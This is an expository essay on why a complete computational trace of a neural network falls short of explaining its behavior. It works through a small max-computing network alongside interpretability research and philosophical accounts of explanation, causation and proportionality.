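# Why a complete computational trace of a model does not explain its behavior

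## What a complete computational trace contains

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks. Anyone who runs such a model on their own machine can record every number it computes, from input to output. The complete record of one run is called a computational trace, or trace for short.

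People who build and study neural networks often cannot say why a network gave one answer rather than another, even when they have a complete trace of its computation. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) describes this situation. The gap between record and explanation interests philosophers, who ask what an explanation is, and neuroscientists, who wonder whether a full recording of a brain would explain thought. It is also a practical matter in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because people who must answer for an AI system need reasons for what it does. Some hold that the trace is the best possible explanation and that people are merely too slow to read it. Others think it lacks something that every explanation needs, and a few suspect that some behavior has no account much shorter than the network itself.

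### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A network consists of units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before and outputs one number. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), an introductory text, splits this into two steps. First, the unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed function to the total to produce its activation. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. Without a nonlinear function between them, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single layer can.

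A model's weights are fixed after training, but its activations change with every input. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, show this difference in the last step of a language model, where the model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Each token's score is computed from its own fixed row of weights and from activations that depend on the text so far, so the same token can score high after one sentence and low after another.

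A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, from input to output. A language model typically does a forward pass, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

### A network small enough to read

Here is a network that takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and has three units in the middle and one at the end:

- Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- Y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- Z = ½ (Y1 + Y2 + Y3)

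Its weights are 1, −1 and ½, and it has no biases. On the input (3, 5), x1 − x2 is −2, so Y1 is 0. Y2 is 2, Y3 is 8, and Z is half of 10. The trace is therefore 0, 2, 8, 5. (A stricter bookkeeper would add the totals before ReLU, which are −2, 2 and 8. It makes no difference to the argument.)

Given two positive numbers, this network outputs the larger one, but that description appears nowhere in the trace. When the inputs are 3 and 5, the output 5 is both the larger number and the second number, and the run gives no reason to prefer either description. To see what the network does, one has to work it out from the rules. At least one of Y1 and Y2 is always zero, and together they add up to the difference between the two inputs. Y3 is the sum of the two inputs. Adding the difference to the sum gives twice the larger input, and the last step halves it.

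*The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) gives the identity max(a, b) = (ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) + a + b)/2, which holds for any two numbers. The small network has one extra ReLU, around the sum, so it matches the identity only when x1 + x2 is not negative. On (−3, −5) it outputs 1, which is neither input. Nobody could learn from the run on (3, 5), however carefully recorded, where the description "outputs the larger number" fails.

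### The size of the record for a language model

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, counts one multiplication and one addition per token for each weight the model uses. That count ignores attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) includes a term for attention, which is small in a large model unless the text is very long.

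A model with 70 billion weights, all of them in use, performs about 2 × 70 billion × 1,000 operations, or 1.4 × 10^14, on a text of 1,000 tokens. Reading one operation per second without stopping would take a person over four million years.

A trace that keeps only the activations and omits the individual multiplications is still very large. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing the last layer's activations alone takes 6.7 terabytes for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each, on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes per number, that is roughly 8,000 numbers per token. A person reading one number per second without stopping would need about three months to read the last layer's activations for a 1,000-token text.

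Hardly anyone keeps such records in ordinary use. According to *TensorCommitments* (2026), current deployments offer almost no way to trace intermediate activations, and only the final text is visible. A complete trace is something people can make when they want one. (Software engineers also use the word "trace" for a log of the messages and tool calls of an AI agent. Such a log leaves out everything that happens inside the network.)

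### Trace, runnable model and experimental access

Writers who call a network "fully observed" may mean that a trace, a runnable model, or experimental access is available. A trace covers one run. A runnable model consists of the weights and code, and can produce a trace for any input. Experimental access is the ability to change any internal value of a runnable model and observe the effects.

| Question | What it takes to answer it | Answer |
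|---|---|---|
| What was Y2 on the input (3, 5)? | The trace | 2 |
| What does the network output on (−3, −5)? | The runnable model | 1 |
| On (3, 5), what would the output have been with Y1 held at 2? | Experimental access | 6 |

The question about holding Y1 at 2 requires an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value regardless of what its usual causes would have made it. No input would produce this state, because Y1 and Y2 are never both above zero. In practice, anyone who has the weights and code can edit the code to make the change, so people who can run a model can usually intervene on it too. But when a company runs the model on its own machines, it decides what outsiders may do, and they may be able to run the model without being able to intervene on it.

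External evaluators often have only black-box access, which lets them send queries and see outputs, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes this from grey-box access, which includes some internal values, and white-box access, which includes everything, even the ability to train the model further. Black-box access is much weaker than holding a runnable model because it yields no traces. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two networks that no number of queries could tell apart, because they follow exactly the same input–output law at the moment they respond. The input reaches the output through every other unit in one network and along a single path in the other.

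Someone who can run a model can inspect its internals and test it on any input, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of only 20 tokens.

A reader can also study a model's weights without running the model. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, can write out the weights of a small network that plays the arcade game Breakout. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave one such network to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The two models could analyze the 20,486 weights but could not run the network. Each translated it into a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra had built the network around an explicit plan (predict where the ball will land,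 move the paddle there), and only 815 of the weights were nonzero. The researchers also trained networks in the ordinary way on three new games of their own. From those weights, Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action does what. The two tests used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but in both cases having every weight did not determine how much the reader learned from them.

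Experimental access also lets researchers test a guess by changing values inside the model. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) present software for doing this and illustrate it on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. They give the model the words "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to the value 10. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". A trace of the normal run would contain the ordinary values of those three neurons among a vast number of others, but it would not show that changing them reverses the meaning of the sentence.

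How much such an experiment shows is disputed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. Records of many runs can show that certain activations correlate with refusal. Changing those activations can show that they affect how often the model refuses under the tested conditions, but not that they are *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks. One can also ask what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with. Joshi and colleagues consider claims about single cases largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a plain activation in a network that reruns exactly, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with only that value changed. Their concern is stronger when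 the experimenter claims to have changed a concept, such as harmfulness, and must show that the activations represent it.

The claim that complete access does not explain behavior is easy to defend when access means the trace of one run, since that trace does not even determine what the two-number network would do on (5, 3). The claim is hardest to defend when access means experimental access. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts the influential view that explaining something means finding what made a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone with experimental access can answer any such question about the network's internal values, one at a time, by doing the experiment. If that person still lacks an explanation, what is missing cannot be the answer to any single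 question of this kind.

### What people use traces for

Traces have several uses that do not require anyone to understand the network. The most obvious is replaying a run. An exact rerun is hard because, according to Hydari and Iqbal, the weights, the text, the procedure for picking tokens, the state of the random number generator and the numerical environment must all stay fixed. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times, with the random choice of tokens switched off, and got 80 different texts. The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order depended on how many requests the server was handling together. Once the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. A stored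 trace preserves what happened on a run even if nobody can reproduce it.

The Feynman test also shows how a record helps to find where a difference arose. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". By comparing traces of two diverging runs, an engineer could find the first sum that came out differently, earlier in the computation.

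A newer use of traces is to check that a computation was done as stated. A customer who pays for a large model cannot easily tell whether the provider substituted a cheaper one. In a method by Ong and colleagues, the provider keeps a compressed record of the largest activations in the last layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker then reruns the text and compares the activations with the record. In their experiments, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. It can verify the computation without anyone knowing why the model wrote what it wrote.

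Traces also supply the large collections of recorded activations used to train many interpretability tools. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying its Gemma 3 models.

### What could still be missing

A complete trace includes every step that determines the output, so no unrecorded cause contributes to it. Given the weights and the input, each value follows from earlier ones by multiplication, addition and ReLU, and the last value is the output. The small network therefore had to output 5 for the input (3, 5).

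Geiger and colleagues begin by imagining that scientists could record brain activity in any detail and change it at will, and ask what work would remain before those scientists could explain thought. They note that researchers often have this power over artificial networks already, limited only by the computing their tools require. In an earlier paper, *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) grant that researchers in one sense have every detailed causal fact about such a model, since its vectors, weights and activation functions account for all it does. But they argue that these facts are typically not transparent to humans.

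That diagnosis fits the four-million-year trace better than it fits the small network. Someone who reads its trace, 0, 2, 8, 5, can check every step in a few seconds and may still not know that the network picks the larger of two numbers. That reader seems to lack something other than a fact about the run.

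## What philosophers have required of an explanation

Whether that reader lacks an explanation depends on what counts as an explanation, which philosophers of science have argued about since the 1940s. A trace looks like a perfect explanation on some of their accounts and explains almost nothing on others.

### Deducing the event from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) begins with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which rises quickly because it expands much more than glass does. This explanation combines particular facts (the tube is glass, it holds mercury, the water is hot) with general laws about how materials conduct heat and expand. Anyone who knew both could have deduced what the mercury would do.

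Hempel and Oppenheim turn the pattern into four conditions:

- The description of the event follows logically from the statements that explain it.
- Those statements include general laws, and the deduction needs them.
- Experiment or observation could test the statements, at least in principle.
- The statements are true.

They add that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether someone produces the deduction before or after the event.

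A neural network seems to fit this account well. In the two-number network, the facts are the inputs 3 and 5, the laws are the four rules, and the output follows by arithmetic. The trace 0, 2, 8, 5 contains no rules, so it meets the conditions only together with the weights. Hempel and Oppenheim accept Galileo's law of free fall, which holds only near the earth's surface, because it follows from Newton's laws together with the earth's mass and radius. The network's rules describe only one computer program, but they could count as general laws for the same reason, since someone could in principle derive them from the laws of physics and the facts about a chip.

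The trace does worse at explaining a regularity. People who study language models often care more about why a model refuses harmful requests in general than about why it refused one. Hempel and Oppenheim explain a regularity by deducing it from more general laws. The small network outputs the larger of any two positive numbers, and this follows from the rules by the argument about sums and differences. That argument meets all four conditions, but even a million traces together would not contain it.

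Even for single events, deduction turned out to be too weak a requirement. The best-known counterexample is a flagpole and its shadow. In van Fraassen's version (*The Scientific Image*, 1980), the pole is 100 feet high and the shadow is 75 feet long. One can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun, and this explains the shadow. One can also deduce the height of the pole from the shadow and the angle, but nobody would accept that the pole is 100 feet high because its shadow is 75 feet long.

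The flagpole problem also arises in the small network. If Y2 is 2 and Y3 is 8, the second input must be 2 more than the first, and the two must add up to 8, so they must be 3 and 5. The deduction is valid, and it uses only true statements and the network's rules. But it doesn't explain the inputs, which were 3 and 5 because somebody typed them in. To rule out this backward deduction as an explanation, a defender of the trace has to add that earlier values explain later ones and never the reverse. That is easy to add, since the code fixes the order, but it is a claim about causes and goes beyond logic.

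Another counterexample concerns irrelevance. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a man who takes his wife's birth control pills and cites them to explain why he has not become pregnant. Every man who takes the pills avoids pregnancy, so the deduction works, but the pills are not the reason. Traces also contain many irrelevant details. In the Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote, about 96% of the weights are zero, so most of the multiplications in a full trace of a run would give zero whatever the state of the game.

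Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, takes a lesson from such cases. He lists conditions that he thinks most theories of explanation can accept, and one of them is that an explanation contains no irrelevant information. If he is right, a complete trace of a large network fails as an explanation because it is complete. (How much an explanation should leave out is a separate dispute, over what philosophers call proportionality.)

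### Tracing the causes

Salmon (1978) concluded in *Why Ask, "Why?"?* that explanations have to describe causes. He considers Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that knows every regularity in nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment, and can therefore calculate the entire past and future. Salmon argues that the demon might still lack "knowledge of the mechanisms of production and propagation of structure in the world". Similarly, sailors before Newton knew how the tides varied with the position and phase of the moon, but rightly believed that they did not understand why.

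Salmon's mechanisms consist of causal processes and causal interactions. A causal process, such as a moving car or a ray of light, carries changes along with it. If a car scrapes a wall, the scratch is still there a mile later. The car's shadow is not a causal process, because a shadow deformed by a wall regains its shape as soon as it has passed the wall. Two processes interact when they meet and change each other, as when billiard balls collide. For Salmon, explaining an event means showing how processes and interactions led up to it.

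A network's trace, read together with its rules, meets this standard very well. Each number corresponds to a physical state of a memory cell, and the hardware moves it from place to place and combines it with other numbers by addition or multiplication. The rules also make it possible to tell causes from correlations. Someone who saw only the small network's numbers from many runs might suspect that Y1 and Y2 suppress each other, because they are never both above zero. The rules show that neither affects the other and that both depend on the same two inputs, a pattern Salmon calls a common cause. So people who have a network's code already have what the demon might lack, yet many of them still say they cannot explain what the network does.

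Hitchcock objects that the net of processes and interactions in Salmon's account contains too little information to determine which parts of it are relevant to the event being explained. A car carries its scratch all the way to the airport, but the scratch does not explain why the driver missed the plane. Likewise, a trace shows which numbers went into which sums, but a number can go into a sum without being relevant to the question someone is asking.

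In *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, Railton (1981) gives detail a larger role in explanation. He argues that every event has an "ideal explanatory text", which sets out every link in the network of causes that led to the event, the mechanisms involved, and a derivation of each law from deeper theory. Nobody could write such a text, and if time is infinitely divisible it would be infinitely long. People explain an event by giving information about its ideal text. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" explains a little because it gets one central feature of the text right, while a physics textbook explains much more.

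Railton's view gives a good argument to those who think a trace explains a model's behavior. Suppose an engineer says that a chatbot refused a request because the request mentioned a weapon. On this view, the engineer's sentence explains the refusal only to the extent that it correctly describes the causal story, and the trace records a large part of that story exactly. One would check the sentence against the trace. If people find the sentence more satisfying, that may be only because they have limited time and patience. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct, since a tidy but false story about a neural network can easily please people. *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Thompson, 2021) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding often feels just like the pleasure of misunderstanding.

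But Railton's ideal text contains much more than a trace. If a fact belongs to the text, so do its causes, the finer facts that make it up, and the coarser facts it helps to make up. The text for the small network's run would therefore include the electrons in the chip and the fact that the network was picking the larger number, both of which the trace omits.

Railton also counts facts about how sensitive an outcome is to its causes as explanatory. His example is a historical account on which the First World War would have happened even if no bomb had exploded in Sarajevo. For the small network, the equivalent fact is that with the second input at 5, the output would have been 5 for any first input from −5 to 5, which a single run cannot show. According to Railton, scientists want to be able to produce any part of an ideal text that someone might need, rather than write out the whole text.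 An AI company can produce any part of the lowest level but often cannot produce the higher-level parts.

Language models often pick the next token at random, giving better odds to tokens with higher scores, and this further complicates explanation. Railton describes a milkweed plant that was still alive a day after a dose of herbicide, though its chance of surviving was 5%. He accepts as an explanation that the plant had this chance and, by chance, survived. A fuller account would add the law behind the 5% and derive it from deeper theory, but nothing would explain why the plant lived rather than died. An improbable token from a language model differs from this case because computers usually get their random numbers from a deterministic program, so a record that includes the program's state lets someone deduce the token exactly. But few people who asked why a chatbot gave bad medical advice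 would be satisfied with the value of a random number as the explanation.

### Explanation in the world and explanation that someone grasps

In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a history of the debate, Salmon distinguishes an ontic from an epistemic conception of explanation. On the ontic conception, which he and Railton hold, to explain an event is to fit it into patterns that exist in the world, whether or not anyone expects the event or feels enlightened. On the epistemic conception, explanation concerns what people know or ask. Salmon classes Hempel's view as epistemic because Hempel thought of an explanation as an argument that gives someone reason to expect the event.

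The two conceptions give different results for improbable events. The laws of physics cover a uranium atom's decay at a given moment, but they give nobody reason to expect it then. Hempel concluded that such an event has no explanation. Railton thought that an explanation needs the laws but need not give reason to expect the event.

The ontic conception implies that the explanation of a neural network's every output already exists and that the trace records much of it. Under the epistemic conception, producing an explanation takes further work, which van Fraassen describes.

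### Why this rather than that

Van Fraassen holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that every why-question contrasts a fact with an implied alternative. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question.

Van Fraassen treats a question as having three parts: the fact to explain, a set of alternatives that he calls the contrast class, and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of factor would count as an answer. An answer has the form "this, in contrast to the others, because A". A must be true and must stand in the relevance relation to the fact and its alternatives. A good answer is probable given what people already know, favors the fact over its alternatives, and does both better than rival answers.

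The situation in which someone asks a question determines the relevance relation. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son says that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The answer is true but impudent, because the father wanted to hear that they were expecting company. If they were rewiring the house and the father feared a short circuit, the same answer would tell him what he needed to know.

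A trace gives the son's kind of answer. For example, it shows that a chatbot refused a request because the first token of the refusal got the highest score, and that it got that score because certain activations had certain values. An engineer looking for a software bug may need this answer, but a customer who wants to know what was wrong with the request does not.

Contrasts also clarify the Feynman test, in which a model answered the same request 1,000 times. The order of the computer's additions varied, and the resulting differences in rounding explain why eight of the texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "New York City" rather than "Queens, New York". They don't explain why the texts named New York rather than Boston, because all 1,000 named New York whatever the order of the additions. Someone who asks only why the model wrote "New York City" could mean either question.

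Van Fraassen also imagines an all-knowing being, but he draws a different lesson from it than Salmon does from Laplace's demon. He calls it a mistake to think that such a being would have the complete explanation of everything, of which humans only ever grasp a part. A being with no particular interests would never ask why anything happened. It would have all the information needed to answer anybody's question, but "that information is, in and by itself, not an explanation". He compares being an explanation to being older, which a person can only be in relation to someone else.

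This fits the position of people who hold a complete record, but Salmon and the philosopher Philip Kitcher noticed that van Fraassen's formal theory puts no limits on the relevance relation. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on November 22, 1963, and takes the influence of the stars as the relevance relation. A true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth then counts as an explanation, and an excellent one by van Fraassen's own criteria. Van Fraassen does say, less formally, that a factor must be scientifically relevant before context can select it. But that brings back the question of what makes a factor relevant, which Hempel and Salmon had struggled to answer.

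Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, report that Salmon turned to Railton's work for a compromise. The ideal text would contain everything objectively relevant, and a person's question would determine which part to report. This division is attractive for neural networks because we can test experimentally whether a factor matters.

### What would have happened otherwise

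In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward built an account of explanation around such experiments. Geiger and colleagues adopt a view drawn from his account, that explaining means finding what makes a difference to an outcome and answering what-if questions. In their summary, an explanation should also let us, at least in principle, manipulate and control the outcome.

The account depends on an exact notion of intervention. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a constant, leaving every other rule alone, and recomputing the values. In the small network on the input (3, 5), replacing the rule for Y2 with "Y2 = 0" leaves Y1 at 0 and Y3 at 8 but lowers Z from 5 to 4, so Y2 made a difference to the output.

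Intervening on a variable differs from finding a run in which it happens to have another value. On (5, 3), Y2 is 0 without an intervention, and the output is still 5 because Y1 is now 2. Someone who only compared the two runs might conclude that Y2 does not matter.

This account avoids the flagpole problem. Making the pole taller lengthens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow another way, such as with a lamp, doesn't change the pole. Similarly, holding Y2 at 0 changes the output but leaves the inputs at 3 and 5.

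Van Fraassen doubted that science could contain facts about what would have happened. He imagines a fuse that leads to a barrel of gunpowder. One person says that if Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion. Another, who knows Tom is careful, says there would be none, since Tom would disconnect the fuse first. Van Fraassen thinks both can be right, because each speaker silently chooses what to keep fixed.

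In a neural network, the definition of an intervention removes most of this choice, because every rule except the overridden one stays in force. We still have to choose which value to give Y2. Holding it at 0 gives an output of 4, and holding it at 4 gives an output of 6. The relevant comparison depends on whether we are asking why the output was not lower or why it was not higher.

The next table applies the accounts of van Fraassen and Woodward to the small network's run on (3, 5).

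| What one has | Why 5 rather than something else? | What if something had been different? |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | No answer, because the trace contains no alternative | No answer |
| The runnable model | 5 rather than 8, because the second input was 5 rather than 8 | On (3, 8), the output is 8 |
| Experimental access | 5 rather than 4, because Y2 was 2 rather than 0 | With Y2 held at 0, the output is 4 |

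Explaining some contrasts requires considering a change to the weights. If the last step subtracted Y1 and Y2 instead of adding them, the network would output the smaller of two positive numbers. So it gave 5 rather than 3 because of the signs of two weights, which no list of activations would include.

Anyone can work out the whole table by hand when there are only four rules, but with billions of weights, each answer takes an experiment, and somebody has to think of the question first. On Woodward's account, an explainer must identify the difference-makers, and experimental access is only a means of looking for them. A person who can test any activation in a large model but has tested none has not yet explained its behavior, just as van Fraassen's all-knowing being has explained nothing before someone asks it a question.

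### Explanations nobody can grasp

Salmon's ontic conception implies that the true account of some behavior would still be an explanation even if it were too long for any human to take in. Thompson broadly agrees, arguing that an explanation is good or bad because of how it relates to the thing it explains, and that human skills change. A theory that baffles scientists today may become easy to use once they have better concepts and tools.

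Thompson applies this to neural networks. In one sense they are "completely transparent", since people can inspect every parameter and activation and know exactly which mathematical function a network computes. She argues that people who still feel there is more to know must have some further goal, and that a network is a black box only relative to a goal. She also warns against assuming that the truth will be simple. Lillicrap and Kording hold that people understand a network only if they can compress their account of it to the length of a textbook. Thompson replies that this is a condition on what humans can use, and that preferring what is easy to use may lead science away from the truth.

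The opposing view is that an explanation must help someone understand. According to Beisbart, a person understands why something happened only if they have an explanation that is correct at least in central respects, accept it with good reason, and can work with it. He applies these conditions to scientists who use neural networks to predict things like the weather. A network may predict well, but the scientists typically do not know whether it contains an explanation of the weather, so they cannot accept or use one.

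Beisbart's list gives a different result for someone who wants to understand the network itself and has its trace and weights. The record is exact, so correctness is not a problem, and nobody has reason to doubt it. But the person may not be able to work with it. Beisbart cites the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that understanding includes being able to say what would follow if the facts were slightly different. He also cites Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible to people who can draw conclusions from it without exact calculation.

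De Regt's test distinguishes between two people who both know all four rules of the small network when only one of them has noticed that the network picks the larger number. Given the input (48,211, 7,306), that person can answer at once, while the other has to do the sums. Both have the complete record, and it is short enough for both to remember.

Still, Thompson's warning applies even to this tiny case. Someone who uses the rule "it picks the larger number" to predict the output for (−3, −5) will be wrong, while doing the sums gives the right answer.

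## Which causes an explanation should cite, and in how much detail

The sentence "it picks the larger number" leaves out almost everything in the trace 0, 2, 8, 5, yet many people would call it the better explanation of what the small network did. In the 1970s and 1980s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Alan Garfinkel gave an argument for preferences of this kind. They were thinking about minds, societies and ecosystems, but the argument carries over to neural networks with little change:

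1. An explanation of a behavior must show what the behavior depends on.
2. A trace contains every value the network computed, but nothing in it marks which of them mattered.
3. Many different traces would have produced the same behavior.
4. So the trace includes detail on which the behavior does not depend, and omits the pattern on which it does.

Here are four runs of the small network that all end in 5.

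| Input | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| (4, 5) | 0 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| (5, 3) | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| (−3, −13) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the first three runs the larger input is 5, but no single row contains that pattern. (The last run gets to 5 another way. Its inputs add up to a negative number, so Y3 is zero and the network outputs half the difference between them.)

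### Pegs, rabbits and pigeons

Elliott Sober's *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (1999) retells and criticizes Putnam's best-known example, a board with two holes. One hole is a circle 1 inch across, and the other is a square 1 inch on each side. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face, about 1.33 inches, is too wide for the circle. Someone could list the properties of every molecule in the peg and the board, and calculate from the list where the peg can go. Putnam thought that such a list was either no explanation or a "terrible" one, and he did not care which. With different molecules, the peg would still fit the same hole as long as the sizes and shapes stayed the same. He held that more general explanations are better, and he quoted Garfinkel's remark that "a good explanation is invariant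 under small perturbations of the assumptions".

Garfinkel's example in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) is a rabbit eaten by a fox in a place with many foxes. We could explain the rabbit's death by saying that it came within reach of that fox at a certain moment, or by saying that there were a lot of foxes around. If the rabbit had taken another path, another fox would probably have caught it. So the number of foxes explains why the rabbit was eaten rather than surviving, which is what anyone who wants to save rabbits needs to know. The encounter sounds more exact, but it explains why this fox ate the rabbit at this time, rather than some other fox later.

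The third case comes from a 1992 paper by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, and the Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) retells it. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. An experimenter shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. Yablo prefers to say that she pecked because the target was red, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red too. Saying that she pecked because it was scarlet leaves this out.

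These cases raise the question of how a general fact can explain anything, when it is always a particular fox that does the eating. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit answered with program explanation. On their view, as *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* describes it, a general fact can explain an effect without causing it. Fred's cough may have caused a conductor's annoyance, but the fact that someone coughed explains it. The name comes from computing, where a program does not itself move electrons, but running it ensures that something in the hardware will produce the result. Jackson and Pettit's *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* describes the opposite view, that a finer-grained explanation is better if all else is equal, as a natural and pervasive assumption.

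Program explanations of a chatbot's behavior are easy to give but fairly hard to get right. Suppose an engineer says that a chatbot refused a request because the request mentioned a weapon. As a program explanation, this means that any request mentioning a weapon would have produced some set of activations that led to a refusal. If a user rewords the request but still mentions the weapon, and the chatbot answers, the explanation was wrong or at least too simple.

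### Proportional causes

The scarlet answer lacks what Yablo calls proportionality. A cause is proportional to its effect if it includes all the detail the effect depends on and no more. In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo makes this precise with the notion of screening off. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Redness screens off scarletness because Sophie would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet, so the scarlet answer is more specific than it needs to be. A cause must also be enough for its effect. If a pigeon has learned to peck only at crimson, "it was red" is not enough to explain a peck, because the pigeon would not have pecked at another shade of red.

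Explanations can be too vague as well as too detailed, and *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* gives examples of both. If a bridge collapses when a bolt snaps suddenly, but could have redistributed the load had the bolt given way gradually, then "the bolt snapped" is too vague because it omits the suddenness. If a platform collapses under 1,600 kilograms, but anything over 1,000 would have brought it down, then citing the exact weight is too detailed. Neural networks contain many such thresholds. For example, a language model that always picks the highest-scoring token writes the same word however large that token's lead over the others.

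Philosophers disagree about how strict the requirement should be. In *Seven Habits*, Yablo makes it a condition that every cause must meet, which implies that the scarlet color did not cause Sophie to peck. Elsewhere he says only that the more proportional candidate is normally preferable. Woodward counts scarlet as a cause, but one that explains the pecking less well. His version suits neural networks better, because nobody wants to deny that activations cause outputs.

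### Removing what makes no difference

Yablo's test compares causes that somebody already has in mind. In his book *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens describes a procedure that starts from a full causal description and works toward the facts that made a difference:

- Begin with facts and laws that together entail the event, arranged so that the deduction follows the order of causes.
- Take out one fact at a time. If the rest still entail the event, leave it out.
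- Make the remaining facts less specific for as long as they still entail the event.
- Stop when any further cut would break the deduction.

An explanation of the small network's output on (3, 5) can start with the inputs, the rules and the trace. It can omit the three middle activations, because the inputs and the rules entail the output without them. It must state that the second input was exactly 5. It must also say something about the first input, since an 8 there would have made the output 8, but "it was 3" can be weakened to "it was from −5 to 5". The rule for Y1 can likewise be weakened to the claim that it gives zero for all those inputs.

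A more general condition, "the larger input was 5, and the sum was not negative", also entails the output, and it covers (5, 3) as well. To include (−3, −13) too, the condition would have to be "either the larger input was 5 and the sum was not negative, or the sum was negative and the inputs were 10 apart". Hardly anyone would accept that as a single explanation. Strevens rules out such mixtures with a requirement he calls cohesion, under which the final description must cover one kind of causal process.

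How general the explanation can be depends heavily on cohesion, and it isn't obvious how to apply it. On (3, 5), the difference between the inputs travels through Y2, and on (5, 3) it travels through Y1. If these count as two kinds of process, the explanation has to stop at "the second input was 5" and can't generalize to "it picks the larger number". If they count as one kind, it can, but we then need a reason for ignoring which unit was active.

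Generality causes another problem when we compare descriptions of different stages of the same process. "The three middle activations added up to 10" guarantees an output of 5 for every row of the table but explains almost nothing. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* discusses a similar case, in which a rock breaks a window. "The rock was thrown or it hit the window" is more general than "the rock was thrown" and still guarantees the breakage. One remedy is to compare only descriptions of what happened at the same time and place. In the mathematical theory of causal abstraction, the counterpart to removing detail is merging values that have the same effects.

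### Whether the detailed account explains anyway

Sober thinks Putnam confused explaining too much with not explaining at all. The peg's molecules make up its size and rigidity, so in Sober's view an account that mentions them still explains why the peg fits the square hole, even if someone doesn't want that much detail. Saying that the peg fits because it is green would be a mistake, since the color has no effect on where the peg goes.

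Putnam's defenders might reply that the molecules don't matter because the peg would still have fitted if they had been different and the dimensions the same. Sober answers that a fair comparison would also ask what would have happened if the dimensions had been different and every molecule the same. That situation is impossible, so the comparison cannot show that the dimensions matter and the molecules do not.

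Some numbers in a large trace are like the green paint, in that an experimenter can change them without affecting the output. Others are like the molecules. Y2 mattered on the input (3, 5), since holding it at 0 lowers the output to 4. The existence of other traces that lead to the same output therefore does not show that most numbers in a trace have no effect. The output does not depend on whether a total of 10 splits into 0, 2 and 8 or into 0, 1 and 9.

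Sober also denies that generality makes an explanation objectively better, so on his view how much detail to give is a matter of taste. Scientists look for general laws and for the details underneath them. When they ask why smoking causes cancer, they want to know which ingredients of the smoke cause it, even if different cigarettes contain different ones.

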